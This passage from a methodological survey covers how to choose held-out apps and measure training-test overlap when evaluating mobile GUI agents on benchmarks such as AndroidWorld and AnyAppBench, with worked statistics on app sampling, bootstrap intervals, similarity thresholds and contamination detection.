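This design still assumes that agents can improve as easily in the new apps as in the original ones. To avoid that assumption, researchers could train two copies of one model for equally long on the same templates, one in Google Clock and the other in Clock You, and test both copies in both apps. Suppose the first copy scores 70% in Google Clock and the second scores 55% there, while in Clock You the first scores 45% and the second 50%. Training in the test app rather than the other app then raises the score by 15 points in Google Clock and 5 in Clock You, or 10 on average. Each comparison is within one app, so it doesn't matter that Clock You is harder.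 Leaving half of the templates out of training would also show how much of the advantage depends on having practised the same tasks.

One pair of apps would not be enough, because the advantage probably varies widely between pairs. If the standard deviation across pairs were 20 points, ten pairs would give a standard error of about 6 points. Pairing all 52 apps in AnyAppBench would give 26 pairs and reduce the standard error to about 4 points, which is enough to detect an advantage of 10 points but not one of 3.

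## How held-out apps are chosen

The number of apps limits how precise such an experiment can be, but the result also depends on which apps the experimenter picks. A held-out app, one deliberately kept out of training, may have little in common with the training apps or be almost a copy of one. Researchers have used five methods to choose held-out apps.

| Method | What is new in the test | Main drawback |
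|---|---|---|
| Split one benchmark's apps | The apps, and often what they are for | Few apps, and the tasks can't match |
| Split the apps within each kind | The apps, but not what they are for | Most benchmarks have only one app of each kind |
| Hold out whole categories | The apps and what they are for | The result depends on how broad the categories are |
| Add new apps of the same kind | Only the apps | Each task needs a new checker in each app |
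| Test on a second benchmark | Whatever the two benchmarks don't share | They may share apps, and their tasks differ |

Splitting an existing benchmark takes the least work, because the emulator, the reset and the checkers already exist. Gu and colleagues did this with AndroidWorld, using 12 apps for training and five for testing. There are 6,188 ways to pick five apps out of 17, and the measured gain could depend on which five are chosen. To use the benchmark more fully, an experimenter could divide the 17 apps into four groups, train four agents on a different three groups each, and test each agent on the group left out of its training. This would require four training runs, but every app would be held out once.

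Training an agent on some apps of each kind and testing it on others shows whether skill with one calendar, for example, carries over to another. AndroidWorld allows few such splits because it has two note-taking apps, Markor and Joplin, but only one calendar, one expense tracker and one recipe app. To split those last three categories, an experimenter has to add apps from elsewhere.

### New tasks, new websites and new domains

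The best-known split of this type is in *Mind2Web* (Deng et al., 2023), which has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, each with a recording of a person completing it. It uses 1,009 tasks for training and divides the rest into three tests. The first has 252 new tasks on websites from the training set. The second has 177 tasks on new websites in domains covered in training, such as travel and shopping. The third has 912 tasks from two domains, information and services, that were left out of training entirely.

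Their best fine-tuned model got 52.0% of individual steps right in the first test, 38.9% in the second and 39.6% in the third. Accuracy therefore fell by about 13 points on new websites, and new domains did not lower it further. Deng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty came from the variety of website designs rather than the subject matter. That seems reasonable, although the three tests contain different tasks, and easier tasks in the third could hide an effect of the new domains. The result also applies only to single steps, because the model completed at most about 5% of whole tasks.

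AndroidControl applied the idea to phones, with 15,283 human demonstrations in 833 apps. In *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) tested separately on demonstrations similar to the training data, on apps absent from training, on new types of task and on new categories of app. More training data steadily improved results on the similar demonstrations but helped much more slowly on the other three groups, especially when the model had only an overall goal and no step-by-step instructions. They concluded that more demonstrations alone may not make an agent reliable on apps and tasks unlike those in its training data.

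Both datasets compare an agent's actions with one recorded solution, so an agent that completes the task in another valid way loses credit. *Learning with Challenges* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a corrected version, AndroidControl-Curated, which partly fixes this by removing factual errors and accepting a tap anywhere inside the right button. Live benchmarks such as AndroidWorld avoid the problem, but most have no training set, so they lack the careful splits of the older datasets.

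Newer models have also weakened the old splits. AndroidControl's "unseen" apps are unseen only by a model trained solely on AndroidControl's own training set. UI-TARS combines several public datasets, and an app missing from one may well appear in another. Each new model therefore needs a new check of which apps are held out.

### How AnyAppBench picked its apps

Tran and colleagues wrote the task templates first, without mentioning any particular app. They then looked for apps that support those tasks and that an agent can operate with the six basic actions.

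Each candidate app was profiled on six properties of its interface: menu depth, how standard its buttons and fields are, how crowded its home screen is, its naming conventions, the gestures it uses and its number of main screens. The profiles were used to drop near-duplicates, but not to set up or score the tasks.

Each pairing of task and app was then checked, and kept if the app supported the same goal, a checker could test for the same result, the attempt ran from set-up to scoring without breaking, and a person could finish the task using only the agent's six actions. The human check matters because an app may require a gesture that the agent cannot make, and every agent would then fail for a reason unrelated to its training.

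Every remaining app supports all ten tasks for its category, so averages are comparable between apps. But this requirement excludes simpler apps that many people use, such as a clock app without world clocks.

Tran and colleagues fixed the whole list before they ran any agent. Had they seen results first, they might have been tempted to replace Chrono, the clock app in which two of the strongest agents failed every attempt, assuming something was wrong with it. An experimenter could also keep adding difficult apps until the gap looked impressive. Neither would require bad faith, since there is nearly always a technical excuse for dropping an app.

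### When two apps are really different

An interface profile describes what an app looks like, not who made it. Apps from the same developer often share code, so they have the same settings screen, file picker and way of confirming a deletion. Training an agent on one then helps it use the others, even if one is a calendar and another is a music player.

AnyAppBench offers a rough way to see how much this could matter. Six of its 41 new apps come from Fossify, a project that maintains forks of the Simple Mobile Tools apps. AndroidWorld's calendar and messaging apps are both from Simple Mobile Tools. The per-app results of Tran and colleagues give these averages for the six kinds of app that include a Fossify version, over all 13 agents and with Google Clock as the original clock app:

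| Apps | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Original AndroidWorld apps | 57% |
| Fossify apps | 47% |
| Other new apps | 36% |

The gap would be about 10 points if the Fossify apps were the only held-out apps, and about 21 if only the other new apps were used. Fossify's relation to the original apps may explain part of this difference, but its apps may also be plain and easy to use. Its fork of the original calendar was the easiest of the new calendars, but its messaging app, also related to the original, was no easier for the agents than the other new apps.

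Two apps can be related even when their names don't show it. AnyAppBench's two new map apps are Organic Maps and CoMaps. CoMaps is a fork of Organic Maps, which descends from the open-source code of Maps.me, one of the nine apps in AndroidLab. An agent trained in AndroidLab has therefore trained on an app related to both.

Apps can also be alike because they are built with the same interface toolkit, a set of ready-made parts such as buttons, menus and date pickers. If two unrelated developers use the same date picker, an agent that has learned to set a date in one app can then set it in the other. D'Oro and colleagues built all 15 DigiWorld apps themselves with one toolkit, React Native. If someone trained an agent in ten of those apps and tested it in the other five, the test apps would have new functions but the same developer and toolkit, so a large gain would be weak evidence that the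 agent would do better in other companies' apps.

Two apps with different developers and toolkits may still do the same job. Adding an event means choosing a title, a date and a time in almost any calendar, however the screen looks. A second calendar is therefore the right test of whether an agent can cope when a user switches calendars, but it is too easy a test for a claim about apps in general. Testing that claim should include kinds of app that were absent from training. Guo and colleagues reported results separately for familiar and unfamiliar categories and found that practice helped much more in the familiar ones.

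### A second benchmark with the same apps

Developers often train in one benchmark's apps and present the score on another as evidence of generalisation. *OpenMobile-2* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests on five benchmarks and argues that a gain on all of them is unlikely to come from fitting one environment. That is sound, but an agent can be familiar with several environments, particularly if they share apps.

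The next table compares the apps in three benchmarks. The MobileWorld column is incomplete because it includes only the apps that D'Oro and colleagues mention when they describe the benchmark's tasks, and they often give the kind of app rather than the product.

| Kind of app | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Clock | Clock | Clock |
| Contacts | Contacts | Contacts | Contacts |
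| Settings | Settings | Settings | Settings |
| Calendar | Simple Calendar Pro | Calendar | Calendar |
| Maps | OsmAnd | Maps.me | Maps |
| Browser | Chrome | | Chrome |
| Messages | Simple SMS Messenger | | Messages |
| Files | Files | | Files |
| Photos | Camera, Simple Gallery Pro | | Camera, Gallery |
| Music | Retro Music | Pi Music | |
| Expenses | Pro Expense | Bluecoins | |
| Other | Markor, Joplin, Tasks, Broccoli, OpenTracks, Audio Recorder, Simple Draw Pro, VLC | Cantook, Zoom | Mail, Mastodon, Mattermost, a shop |

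Clock, Contacts and Settings appear in AndroidWorld, AndroidLab and MobileWorld. They are standard parts of an Android phone, so the versions are probably similar, if not identical. An agent trained in AndroidWorld has therefore already used apps with the same names as three of AndroidLab's nine. It has also used a calendar app, though perhaps not the same one. AndroidWorld and MobileWorld also share Chrome.

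This complicates the claims made for V-Droid. Dai and colleagues treat AndroidWorld as their in-domain test and report that they excluded AndroidLab's apps from training. But the two benchmarks share three apps, so either V-Droid did not train in those three or AndroidLab was not entirely held out. Xiao and colleagues handled the problem better when they tested UI-Mem, reporting results for the five AndroidLab apps missing from their training. These are the same five that have no namesake or obvious near-equivalent among the AndroidWorld apps in the first four rows of the table. Of the five, Maps.me does have an AndroidWorld counterpart, but it is a quite different map app.

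The number of apps in a training environment is not enough to show whether an agent was tested on unfamiliar apps. In *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated their training data in a virtual environment with 20 apps, then tested their agent on AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, which have 20 apps each. Readers would have to compare the names of the apps in training and testing to know whether the agent scored its 76.6% on AndroidWorld in familiar apps, unfamiliar ones or a mixture.

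Kang and colleagues' system, MobileGen, measures how difficult a task an agent can manage and then generates training tasks slightly harder than that. They fine-tuned three models on 500 trajectories each and reported that only 20 of the apps in AndroidControl-Curated had appeared in training. The original AndroidControl has 833 apps, so the overlap is probably a small share of the apps. It could be a larger share of the test tasks, because a few popular apps may account for many of them.

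| Starting model | AndroidWorld | AndroidControl-Curated, hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 25.0% to 40.5% | 25.6% to 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.0% to 45.7% | 24.0% to 38.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 29.3% to 42.2% | 27.6% to 36.6% |

The average gain is 14.4 points on AndroidWorld and 11.1 on AndroidControl-Curated. Kang and colleagues don't say how many AndroidWorld apps are familiar, but some of their sample trajectories come from one of them, Simple Calendar Pro. Inflation would produce a smaller gain where fewer apps are familiar. But the difference between the two gains doesn't measure inflation, because AndroidWorld checks the final state of a live phone, while AndroidControl-Curated compares actions with a recording.

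The disclosure would be much more informative if it named the 20 apps and gave the success rate in each. Readers could then compare familiar and unfamiliar apps within one benchmark, scored in the same way. Kang and colleagues also describe their third benchmark, GUIOdyssey, as out-of-distribution, but they mean that its screen sizes and devices are new, not that its apps are. Readers could easily confuse the two claims.

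### Training in more apps

Carefully chosen test apps show how large the problem is, and training on more apps may reduce it. In an experiment, Yan and colleagues fixed the amount of training data at 2,000 trajectories and varied only the number of apps they came from. The five training sets covered 15, 25, 35, 45 and 53 apps, and every set included the same 15.

| Training apps | Trajectories from the 15 familiar apps | Success in familiar apps | Success in unseen apps |
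|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 73.7% | 60.7% |
| 53 | 39.1% | 71.4% | 67.5% |

With 53 apps, the agent had an average of about 52 trajectories in each familiar app, compared with 133 before. Its success rate in those apps fell by only 2.3 points, while its success rate in AndroidWorld apps it had never trained in rose by 6.8 points. Most of the extra training in the 15 apps had evidently added little, and the same amount of training in other apps helped more.

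The narrowly trained agent scores higher in the training apps, but the broadly trained agent is better in new apps. A benchmark confined to the training apps would therefore rank the two agents in the wrong order for most users, and a developer who relied on it would choose the worse training set.

The gap between familiar and unseen apps shrank from 13.0 points to 3.9. The unseen apps may be harder, and the starting model's scores in the two groups of apps are missing, so neither figure can be read as the amount of inflation. Comparisons between training sets do control for difficulty, since the unseen apps stay the same.

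Chance may account for some of the 6.8-point improvement. If the 15 familiar apps all belong to AndroidWorld, only five of its apps remain for the test. Those five would have 29 of the 116 tasks if tasks were spread evenly across apps, and 6.8 points would be about two tasks in a single run. The team's trained models had standard deviations of 1.5 to 3.5 points across seeds on the full benchmark. The standard deviation should be about twice as large on a quarter of the tasks, although averaging over several seeds would reduce it.

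Some of the added apps may also closely resemble the unseen ones. Yan and colleagues had 62 apps on their emulator, including several file managers and a second calendar, and a training set of 53 must contain most of them. If the unseen apps included AndroidWorld's file manager, practice in three other file managers could raise the score without making the agent better in general. Reporting the gain separately for unseen apps with and without a similar app in training would distinguish general improvement from this narrower kind.

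### How many apps are enough

Suppose an agent's success rate varies from app to app with a standard deviation s, and an experimenter tests it in A apps drawn at random from those of interest. The standard error of the average is then

standard error = s / √A

A typical agent's scores across the 41 new apps in AnyAppBench have a standard deviation of about 29 points. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error of the agent's average score is 13.4 points with five apps and 4.7 with 41. With five held-out apps, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors in each direction, so an agent that averages 50% could have a true average anywhere between 13% and 87%. More attempts at each task would barely narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of apps.

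Gains may vary less than scores. An app that is hard before training usually remains fairly hard afterwards, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty. If the scores before and after training both have a standard deviation s, and their correlation across apps is r, then

standard deviation of the gain = s × √(2(1 − r))

With s = 30 and r = 0.8, this is 19 points. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and at 0.5 pairing would have no advantage.

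| Held-out apps | Standard error of a score | Standard error of a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.4 points | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 9.5 points | 6.0 points |
| 20 | 6.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 41 | 4.7 points | 3.0 points |

On these figures, Gu and colleagues' gain of 8.3 points in five new apps is about one standard error.

Real data on training gains across many held-out apps are scarce, but the sub-goal experiment in AnyAppBench makes a similar paired comparison, testing agents on the same apps with and without a list of sub-goals. Averaged over the five agents, success without the list had a standard deviation of 18 points across the 41 new apps, while the change caused by the list had a standard deviation of only 7 points. Pairing can therefore make estimates of a gain much more precise. However, training is a stronger intervention than a list of sub-goals, and its effects probably vary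 more between apps.

The formula also assumes that apps are sampled at random, which benchmark designers don't do. Tran and colleagues chose apps for variety, which may exaggerate the spread. They also needed apps that a program can reset and check, which favours small open-source apps over the banking, shopping and social apps that people use every day. Even a precise average over the small open-source apps may be a poor guide to performance on the everyday ones.

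### Why the apps need resampling

Researchers often calculate a confidence interval with a bootstrap. They draw items at random from their own results, with some items drawn more than once and others left out, and recalculate the average. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the averages shows how uncertain the original average is, though the spread depends on the kind of item they draw.

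D'Oro and colleagues use a hierarchical bootstrap. Within each app, they resample task templates, then starting conditions for each template, and then attempts under each condition. They average within each app and then across apps. In simulations modelled on DigiWorld, resampling attempts alone gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 17% of the time. Resampling starting conditions as well raised this to 56%, and resampling templates too raised it to 95%.

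The evaluation keeps the same 15 apps fixed when calculating the interval, because they were chosen rather than randomly sampled and each is meant to count equally. This is the right method for a claim about those 15 apps. The interval covers chance variation across tasks, starting conditions and attempts, but not the possibility that 15 other apps would have given a different average.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent succeeds 90% of the time in one app and 10% in another, and an experimenter has measured both rates almost exactly. If the apps are treated as fixed, the interval for the average is a narrow band around 50%. But those two results don't justify a confident prediction of 50% in a third app.

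For a claim about unseen apps, the variance of the average has two parts:

variance = (variance between apps + average error variance within an app) / A

Fixing the apps removes the first part. With 15 apps, a spread of 30 points between them and an error of 5 points within each, the standard error is 1.3 points if the apps are fixed and 7.9 if they are a sample. The narrower interval would make a difference of 4 points between two agents look convincing, when it says little about how they compare in other apps. (Comparing the agents app by app would narrow the wider interval somewhat, for the same reason that pairing helps with gains.)

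AnyAppBench's main result also becomes less certain when the apps are treated as a sample. Tran and colleagues report a gap of 11.4 points between original and new apps for 11 agents, with an interval of 9.1 to 14.1. They calculated this interval by resampling individual results, so it doesn't fully reflect the uncertainty from the choice of apps. Calculating a separate gap for each of the ten kinds of app, over all 13 agents and with Google Clock as the original, gives an average of 14.4 points with a standard error of 3.8. The 95% interval is then roughly 6 to 23 points, which is much wider but still clearly above zero.

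Their sub-goal analysis comes closer to what is needed because it draws whole combinations of agent and app. For messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks, the interval for the effect of sub-goals is −0.6 to 5.2 points in 18 new apps and −2.0 to 14.8 in five original ones. The second interval is wider mostly because it covers fewer apps. Even these intervals may be too narrow, since the method treats five agents in the same app as independent evidence, when a confusing menu in that app may cause problems for all five.

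The remedy is to start the bootstrap by resampling apps, keeping all of each app's results together. With five apps, though, only 126 different samples are possible, and the bootstrap understates the standard error by about a tenth. It is simpler and safer to calculate the gain in each app and use an ordinary t-interval, which allows for small samples.

### A selection procedure

1. Decide what the result should be about. "Other calendars" and "other Android apps" call for different held-out apps, and one average over both groups would be hard to interpret.

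2. List every app from every stage of training, by exact product and version, including apps used to generate demonstrations. Add their forks and any simulated copies. If the starting model's training data are secret, say so, because the test can then establish only that the apps were absent from the later training.

3. Take candidates from an outside source, such as the categories of an app store, and don't rely on apps that happen to be installed already. Check that each can be reset and scored, and have a person complete every task with the agent's actions. Keep a record of the rejected apps and the reasons, since these reveal which apps the result doesn't cover.

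4. Compare the remaining candidates with the training apps by developer, toolkit and function, as well as by interface. Remove near-copies, then choose at random within each kind of app. Two or more apps of each kind make it possible to tell a difficult kind from a difficult app.

5. Set the number of apps by the precision required, A = (s / standard error)². For a standard error of 5 points, this means 36 apps if the aim is to measure a score with a spread of 30, or 15 if the aim is to measure a gain with a spread of 19. Extra apps are usually worth more than extra attempts in the same ones.

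6. Fix the apps, tasks and step limits before running any agent. Use a separate group of apps for development, because an agent repeatedly adjusted to the held-out apps will gradually fit them too.

7. Run the starting model and the trained agent under identical conditions, in both the benchmark's apps and the held-out ones. Publish the success rate in each app, and calculate the interval by resampling whole apps.

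## Measuring overlap by comparing instructions, screens and app lists

A developer who has already trained an agent in a benchmark's apps can no longer hold those apps out, but can still report how much the training and the test overlap. Most such reports compare only the wording of the tasks. This is easy to do, but a phone task also has a starting state, a series of screens and an app, and its instruction may contain little information about them.

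| Measure | Overlap it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of instructions | The same task instance | The same template with new values |
| Shared word sequences | Copied passages | Short templates and paraphrases |
| Cosine similarity of instructions | Many shared templates and functions | Shared apps, if the tasks differ |
| Screen matching | Shared screens, and through them shared apps | Shared functions in apps that look different |
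| App lists | Shared apps | Renamed copies, and how much the agent practised in each app |

### Shared words

The simplest check looks for training instructions that are identical to test instructions. Programs usually tidy the text first, so that a stray comma doesn't hide a match. The audit in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), for example, ignores capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces. An exact match means a training task and a test task have the same wording, though their starting states may still differ.

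A search for exact matches fails as soon as a value in an instruction changes, so it can miss training on the test's own templates. Yan and colleagues found no exact matches between their training goals and four benchmarks, which rules out verbatim copying but little else.

A looser check is to search for shared sequences of words. *Tmax* (2026), which presents agents that work through a computer's command line, flags a training task if any sequence of 13 tokens (words or parts of words) in it also occurs in a benchmark task. By this test, Tmax's training tasks have no overlap with either of its benchmarks.

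Thirteen words is long for a phone task instruction. In the Markor template for creating a note, the fixed wording runs for at most seven words before a file name or the note's text interrupts it. Two versions with different values therefore never share a 13-word sequence, and the check would find no overlap even if an agent had been trained only on other versions of this template.

Long windows can also produce false matches. Several AndroidWorld questions about the calendar and the to-do list end with the same 18 words on how to format the answer, so a question about one app would match a question about the other. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia language models, avoids this by removing boilerplate before comparing texts. It also scores each pair by the share of the test question's word sequences that occur in the training text, so a single shared phrase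 counts for less.

### Cosine similarity

To catch paraphrases, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. For two vectors u and v,

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and their products add up to 24, so their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. Yan and colleagues used an OpenAI model that produces 3,072 for each instruction.

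Let T be the set of test tasks. The score of a training goal g is its similarity to the test task it resembles most:

s(g) = max over t in T of cos(g, t)

*OpenMobile* (April 2026) reports these scores for about 2,800 synthetic instructions. Its developers generated them by exploring AndroidWorld's emulator, without using the test instructions. About 3.5% of the synthetic instructions, or roughly 98, score above 0.7. That is more than in AndroidControl or AMEX, another dataset of human demonstrations, as expected for instructions written for the benchmark's own apps.

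The paper also lists the nearest training instruction for each of the 116 test tasks. These pairs are shortened:

| Test task | Nearest training instruction | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Take one video | Switch the camera to video mode and record a short clip | 0.502 |
| Create a contact for Ahmed dos Santos with a given number | Create a contact for Alice Smith with a given number | 0.527 |
| Text a given message to a given number | The same, with another message and number | 0.631 |
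| Delete the expense "Taxi Fare" | Delete "Taxi Fare" from the recent expenses | 0.760 |
| Open task.html in Chrome, then steer an X to the corner of a grid | Open task.html in Chrome | 0.803 |
| Count the to-dos in Joplin's "Travel" folder | Count Joplin's to-dos that start with the word "Travel" | 0.845 |

The two tasks in the first pair are practically the same, yet they score lowest of the six pairs. The last pair scores highest, but one task requires the agent to open a folder and the other to read titles. The scores seem to depend more on wording than on what the agent has to do. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found a more extreme case of the same weakness, in which a sentence and its negation scored 0.96. That error matters less for a GUI agent, since turning Wi-Fi on and off uses the same switch.

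The list also contains signs of overlap that the scores don't account for. A training instruction mentions task.html, a file from three of AndroidWorld's test tasks, which suggests that the benchmark's files were on the emulator when the developers explored it. Several instructions also mention recipes, songs and messages that appear in the test.

Contamination could also come through the prompt for generating instructions. One of its examples of a good task is a question about which tasks due this week are unfinished, with an instruction to answer with titles only. One of AndroidWorld's to-do questions is very similar. The developers kept the test instructions out of the generator, but whoever wrote the prompt's examples may have had the benchmark's style in mind.

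### Which way to compare

A low share of similar training goals doesn't mean that a low share of the test is familiar. To measure that, one has to start from each test task t and find its nearest neighbour in the set of training goals, G:

c(t) = max over g in G of cos(g, t)

In *OpenMobile*'s list, 42 of the 116 test tasks, or 36%, have a training neighbour with a similarity above 0.7. This is about ten times the published 3.5%, although both figures come from the same instructions and threshold. The nearest neighbours of these 42 tasks are only 26 different training instructions, less than 1% of the dataset. One of them, a request for the titles of all events on 17 October, is the nearest neighbour of five calendar questions.

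The close neighbours are also concentrated in a few apps. They cover 15 of the 17 calendar tasks, all six to-do tasks and nine of the 13 recipe tasks, but only one of the 13 tasks for managing notes and folders in Markor and none of the six text-message tasks. The agent trained in all of these apps, so the low figures for Markor and messages don't mean that it was unfamiliar with those apps.

Yan and colleagues report how many training goals closely resemble AndroidWorld tasks, but not how many of those tasks they match. Of their 7,718 goals for emulator apps, 86 (1.11%) have a similarity score above 0.7. The highest score is 0.892 and the average is 0.434. Those 86 goals could all resemble the same test task or each resemble a different one, so anywhere from 1% to 74% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks could closely resemble a training goal.

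The 1.11% figure is also little improvement on *OpenMobile*'s 3.5%. The percentage fell by about two thirds, but the number of similar goals only fell from about 98 to 86. Most of the change comes from the larger training set, which also includes many more apps. Adding ten thousand instructions for a weather app would lower the percentage further without making the agent any less familiar with the test.

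Yan and colleagues also compared 2,475 training goals for reinforcement learning with the 215 tasks of MobileGym++ Bench, their own benchmark of simulated apps. Of these goals, 151 (6.1%) had a similarity score above 0.7, and none scored above 0.9. Of the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning, 2.25% scored above 0.7 against the same benchmark. The reinforcement-learning run used only 512 of the 2,475 goals, so if these were typical, about 31 of them were close to a test task. It is again unknown how many of the 215 tasks they resemble.

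Outside research on GUI agents, *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing physics simulations, compares each of its 200 test instructions with 1,000 training instructions. The similarity between a test instruction and its nearest training instruction averages 0.41, with a maximum of 0.63.

### Choosing a threshold

Neither *OpenMobile* nor Yan and colleagues give a reason for using 0.7. *PhysCodeBench* uses the same embedding model and counts two instructions as near-duplicates only above 0.85. When *OpenMobile*'s developers removed duplicates from their own training instructions, they used 0.8. The choice matters a great deal for the result:

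| Threshold | AndroidWorld tasks with a closer *OpenMobile* neighbour |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 78 (67%) |
| 0.7 | 42 (36%) |
| 0.8 | 4 (3%) |
| 0.9 | 0 |

The two requests to delete "Taxi Fare" are the same request in slightly different words, yet they score only 0.760. This makes Yan and colleagues' finding that no goal exceeds 0.9 less reassuring.

A similarity threshold is easier to interpret next to scores for pairs whose relation is known. *Agent-R²* (2026), which presents an agent for office work, reports such scores for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The average GDPval prompt has a similarity of 0.43 to its nearest training instruction, 0.46 to the nearest other prompt in the benchmark and 0.93 to a paraphrase of itself. On average, then, a test prompt is slightly less similar to its nearest training instruction than to its nearest neighbor in the benchmark. These values can't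 be applied directly to phone tasks because they depend on the embedding model and on the length and style of the texts.

AndroidWorld makes it easy to produce equivalent reference points. A developer could change the seed to generate many pairs known to share a template, then compare their similarity with that of pairs that share only an app. The pairs above suggest that the two ranges of similarity would overlap heavily, in which case no single threshold could separate them.

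A sensible alternative is to use the score only to find candidates. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a procedure in which Claude Opus 4.6 rates how serious the overlap is between two texts if their cosine similarity reaches 0.75 or they have a high share of word sequences in common. For a phone benchmark, a judge model could also identify whether two tasks share an instance, a template or a function, which would be more informative than a number. But with only 116 test tasks, a person could read the five nearest neighbours of each in an afternoon.

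### Starting states and screens

Comparing instructions, however thoroughly, leaves out the starting state and the checker. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough text comparison between 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test instances that deliberately excludes reference answers and expected outcomes. *EvoCUA* (2026), which presents an agent for operating computers, describes a broader check. Its developers use a language model to remove instructions equivalent to test queries, drop tasks in certain domains if the apps start with identical settings, and check that the success conditions and reference files don't overlap with the benchmark's.

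Comparing files would be useful on phones too. *Agent-R²* computed a hash (a short code that is the same for identical files) for every training file and found no match with the benchmarks' files. A similar check on the emulator behind *OpenMobile* might have flagged task.html, provided the file's contents were unchanged.

A perceptual hash is designed to tolerate small differences between screenshots, such as a clock advancing by one minute, that would completely change an ordinary hash. The usual method shrinks the image to a small greyscale square and records its broad pattern of light and dark as a string of bits, often 64. The similarity of two screens is the share of bits that match.

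*OpenMobile* used perceptual hashes to build a map of each app. A program tapped and typed at random for ten steps at a time, which produced many nearly identical screenshots. It treated two screenshots as the same screen if their hashes had a similarity of at least 0.95, which allows up to three bits to differ in a 64-bit hash. Merging the duplicates joined the separate runs into a single map of which screens lead to which, and a language model then used the map to write tasks.

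The developers did not use the hashes to compare training screens with test screens. Neither did Yan and colleagues, who merged similar screenshots in much the same way, and nor does any other overlap check described here. One could make this comparison by collecting the screens from successful test runs, hashing them, and reporting the share with a close match in the training data. AndroidWorld fixes its app versions, so the same menu should look almost the same each time.

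Comparing perceptual hashes of screenshots would detect shared apps even if every instruction were new. It would be poor at detecting shared task instances, because a perceptual hash discards fine detail, and two notes with different names can have similar hashes. A dark theme could cause the opposite error by making a screen from the training data appear new. Nearly blank screens from unrelated apps might match by accident, and the home screen and keyboard appear in almost every phone agent's training data. A developer would need to remove those common screens and test the method on apps known to be absent from training to measure its false-match rate.

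### Comparing app lists

For app-level overlap, the most direct measure is also the simplest. Let A_train be the apps used in training and A_test those in the test. The share of test apps that the agent has trained in is

|A_train ∩ A_test| / |A_test|

*IntentCUA* (2026), which presents a computer-use agent that learns from recordings of people at work, reports overlap by domain. Its recordings cover 36 domains and its test tasks cover 63, with 22 in common. The shared domains make up 35% of the test domains and 61% of the training domains. Because this method counts rare and common domains equally, the share of test tasks in domains that also appear in the recordings could be quite different from 35%.

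The app overlap is 100% for Yan and colleagues, whose list of 62 emulator apps includes all 20 that AndroidWorld's tasks use, from Markor and Broccoli to the sound recorder. It also includes support apps that come with the AndroidWorld suite. The list shows only which apps were installed, but the appendix gives an average length of 11.9 steps for AndroidWorld trajectories in the training data, so the agent clearly practised there.

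Only 1.11% of the training goals closely resemble an AndroidWorld task, but every app in the test was available in training. The low similarity is fair evidence that the smaller model's rise from 54.3% to 74.0% on AndroidWorld doesn't come mainly from training on instructions like the test's, but it doesn't show that the model would have gained as much in other apps.

It is less clear whether Yan and colleagues collected training data in MobileWorld's apps. They don't say so outright, but in their appendix they give an average length for MobileWorld trajectories (8.8 steps) when describing the training data, and they count MobileWorld among the benchmarks that "share a runtime with training". The emulator list includes one app that MobileWorld uses, the workplace chat app Mattermost, but not another, the social network Mastodon.

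The agent most likely trained in at least some of MobileWorld's apps. Its text overlap with that benchmark is even lower, with 30 goals (0.39%) scoring above 0.7. The smaller model's success rate on MobileWorld's screen-only tasks rose from 12.8% to 38.5%, but without results for each app, readers can't tell how much of that rise came from unfamiliar apps.

### Detecting contamination from behaviour

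When developers publish neither their training tasks nor their apps, outsiders can examine only the model. Several methods check for signs of memorisation, such as unusual confidence on test questions. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on models they had deliberately contaminated.

Researchers put half of the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks into the training data and held out the other half. A detector then scored every question, and they measured how often a question from the training half scored higher than one from the held-out half, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

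The contamination entered through supervised fine-tuning and raised one model's average score from 38.4% to 47.2%. Some detectors worked at that point. Several that need only the model reached about 73%, and one that assumes knowledge of the training data's distribution reached 89%. Wang and colleagues then trained the model further on uncontaminated questions with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method Gu and colleagues used for phone agents. Detection kept getting weaker over the 156 steps of their longest run.

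After a round of clean reinforcement learning hid the evidence of contamination, the contaminated model still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had never seen the test questions. Wang and colleagues trace this concealment to how this family of algorithms weights and limits its updates, so other reinforcement learning methods with the same feature probably hide contamination too.

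In another experiment, researchers took models that could already reason well and, as the last step of training, contaminated them with half of each benchmark. Scores rose sharply, but almost every contamination detector performed close to chance. The models also became more confident on the unseen half, because its questions resembled those in the training half.

Wang and colleagues didn't test GUI agents, but that last result points to a problem that should be worse for such agents. An agent that has practised for weeks in Markor will probably act confidently on every Markor task, including those it has never attempted. A detector that compares seen and unseen tasks would then find no difference, even though the agent knows the app thoroughly.

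### What developers should disclose

Since outsiders can't reliably recover this information from the model, they depend on what its developers publish. The following would be enough for a reader to judge the overlap:

- The name and version of every app used in training, at each stage, with the number of trajectories or attempts in each.
- For every test task, the nearest training instruction and its similarity, along with the embedding model.
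- The templates and random seeds used in training, if the tasks came from a benchmark.
- The prompts and examples used to generate tasks, and whether the benchmark's files or data were on the training emulator.

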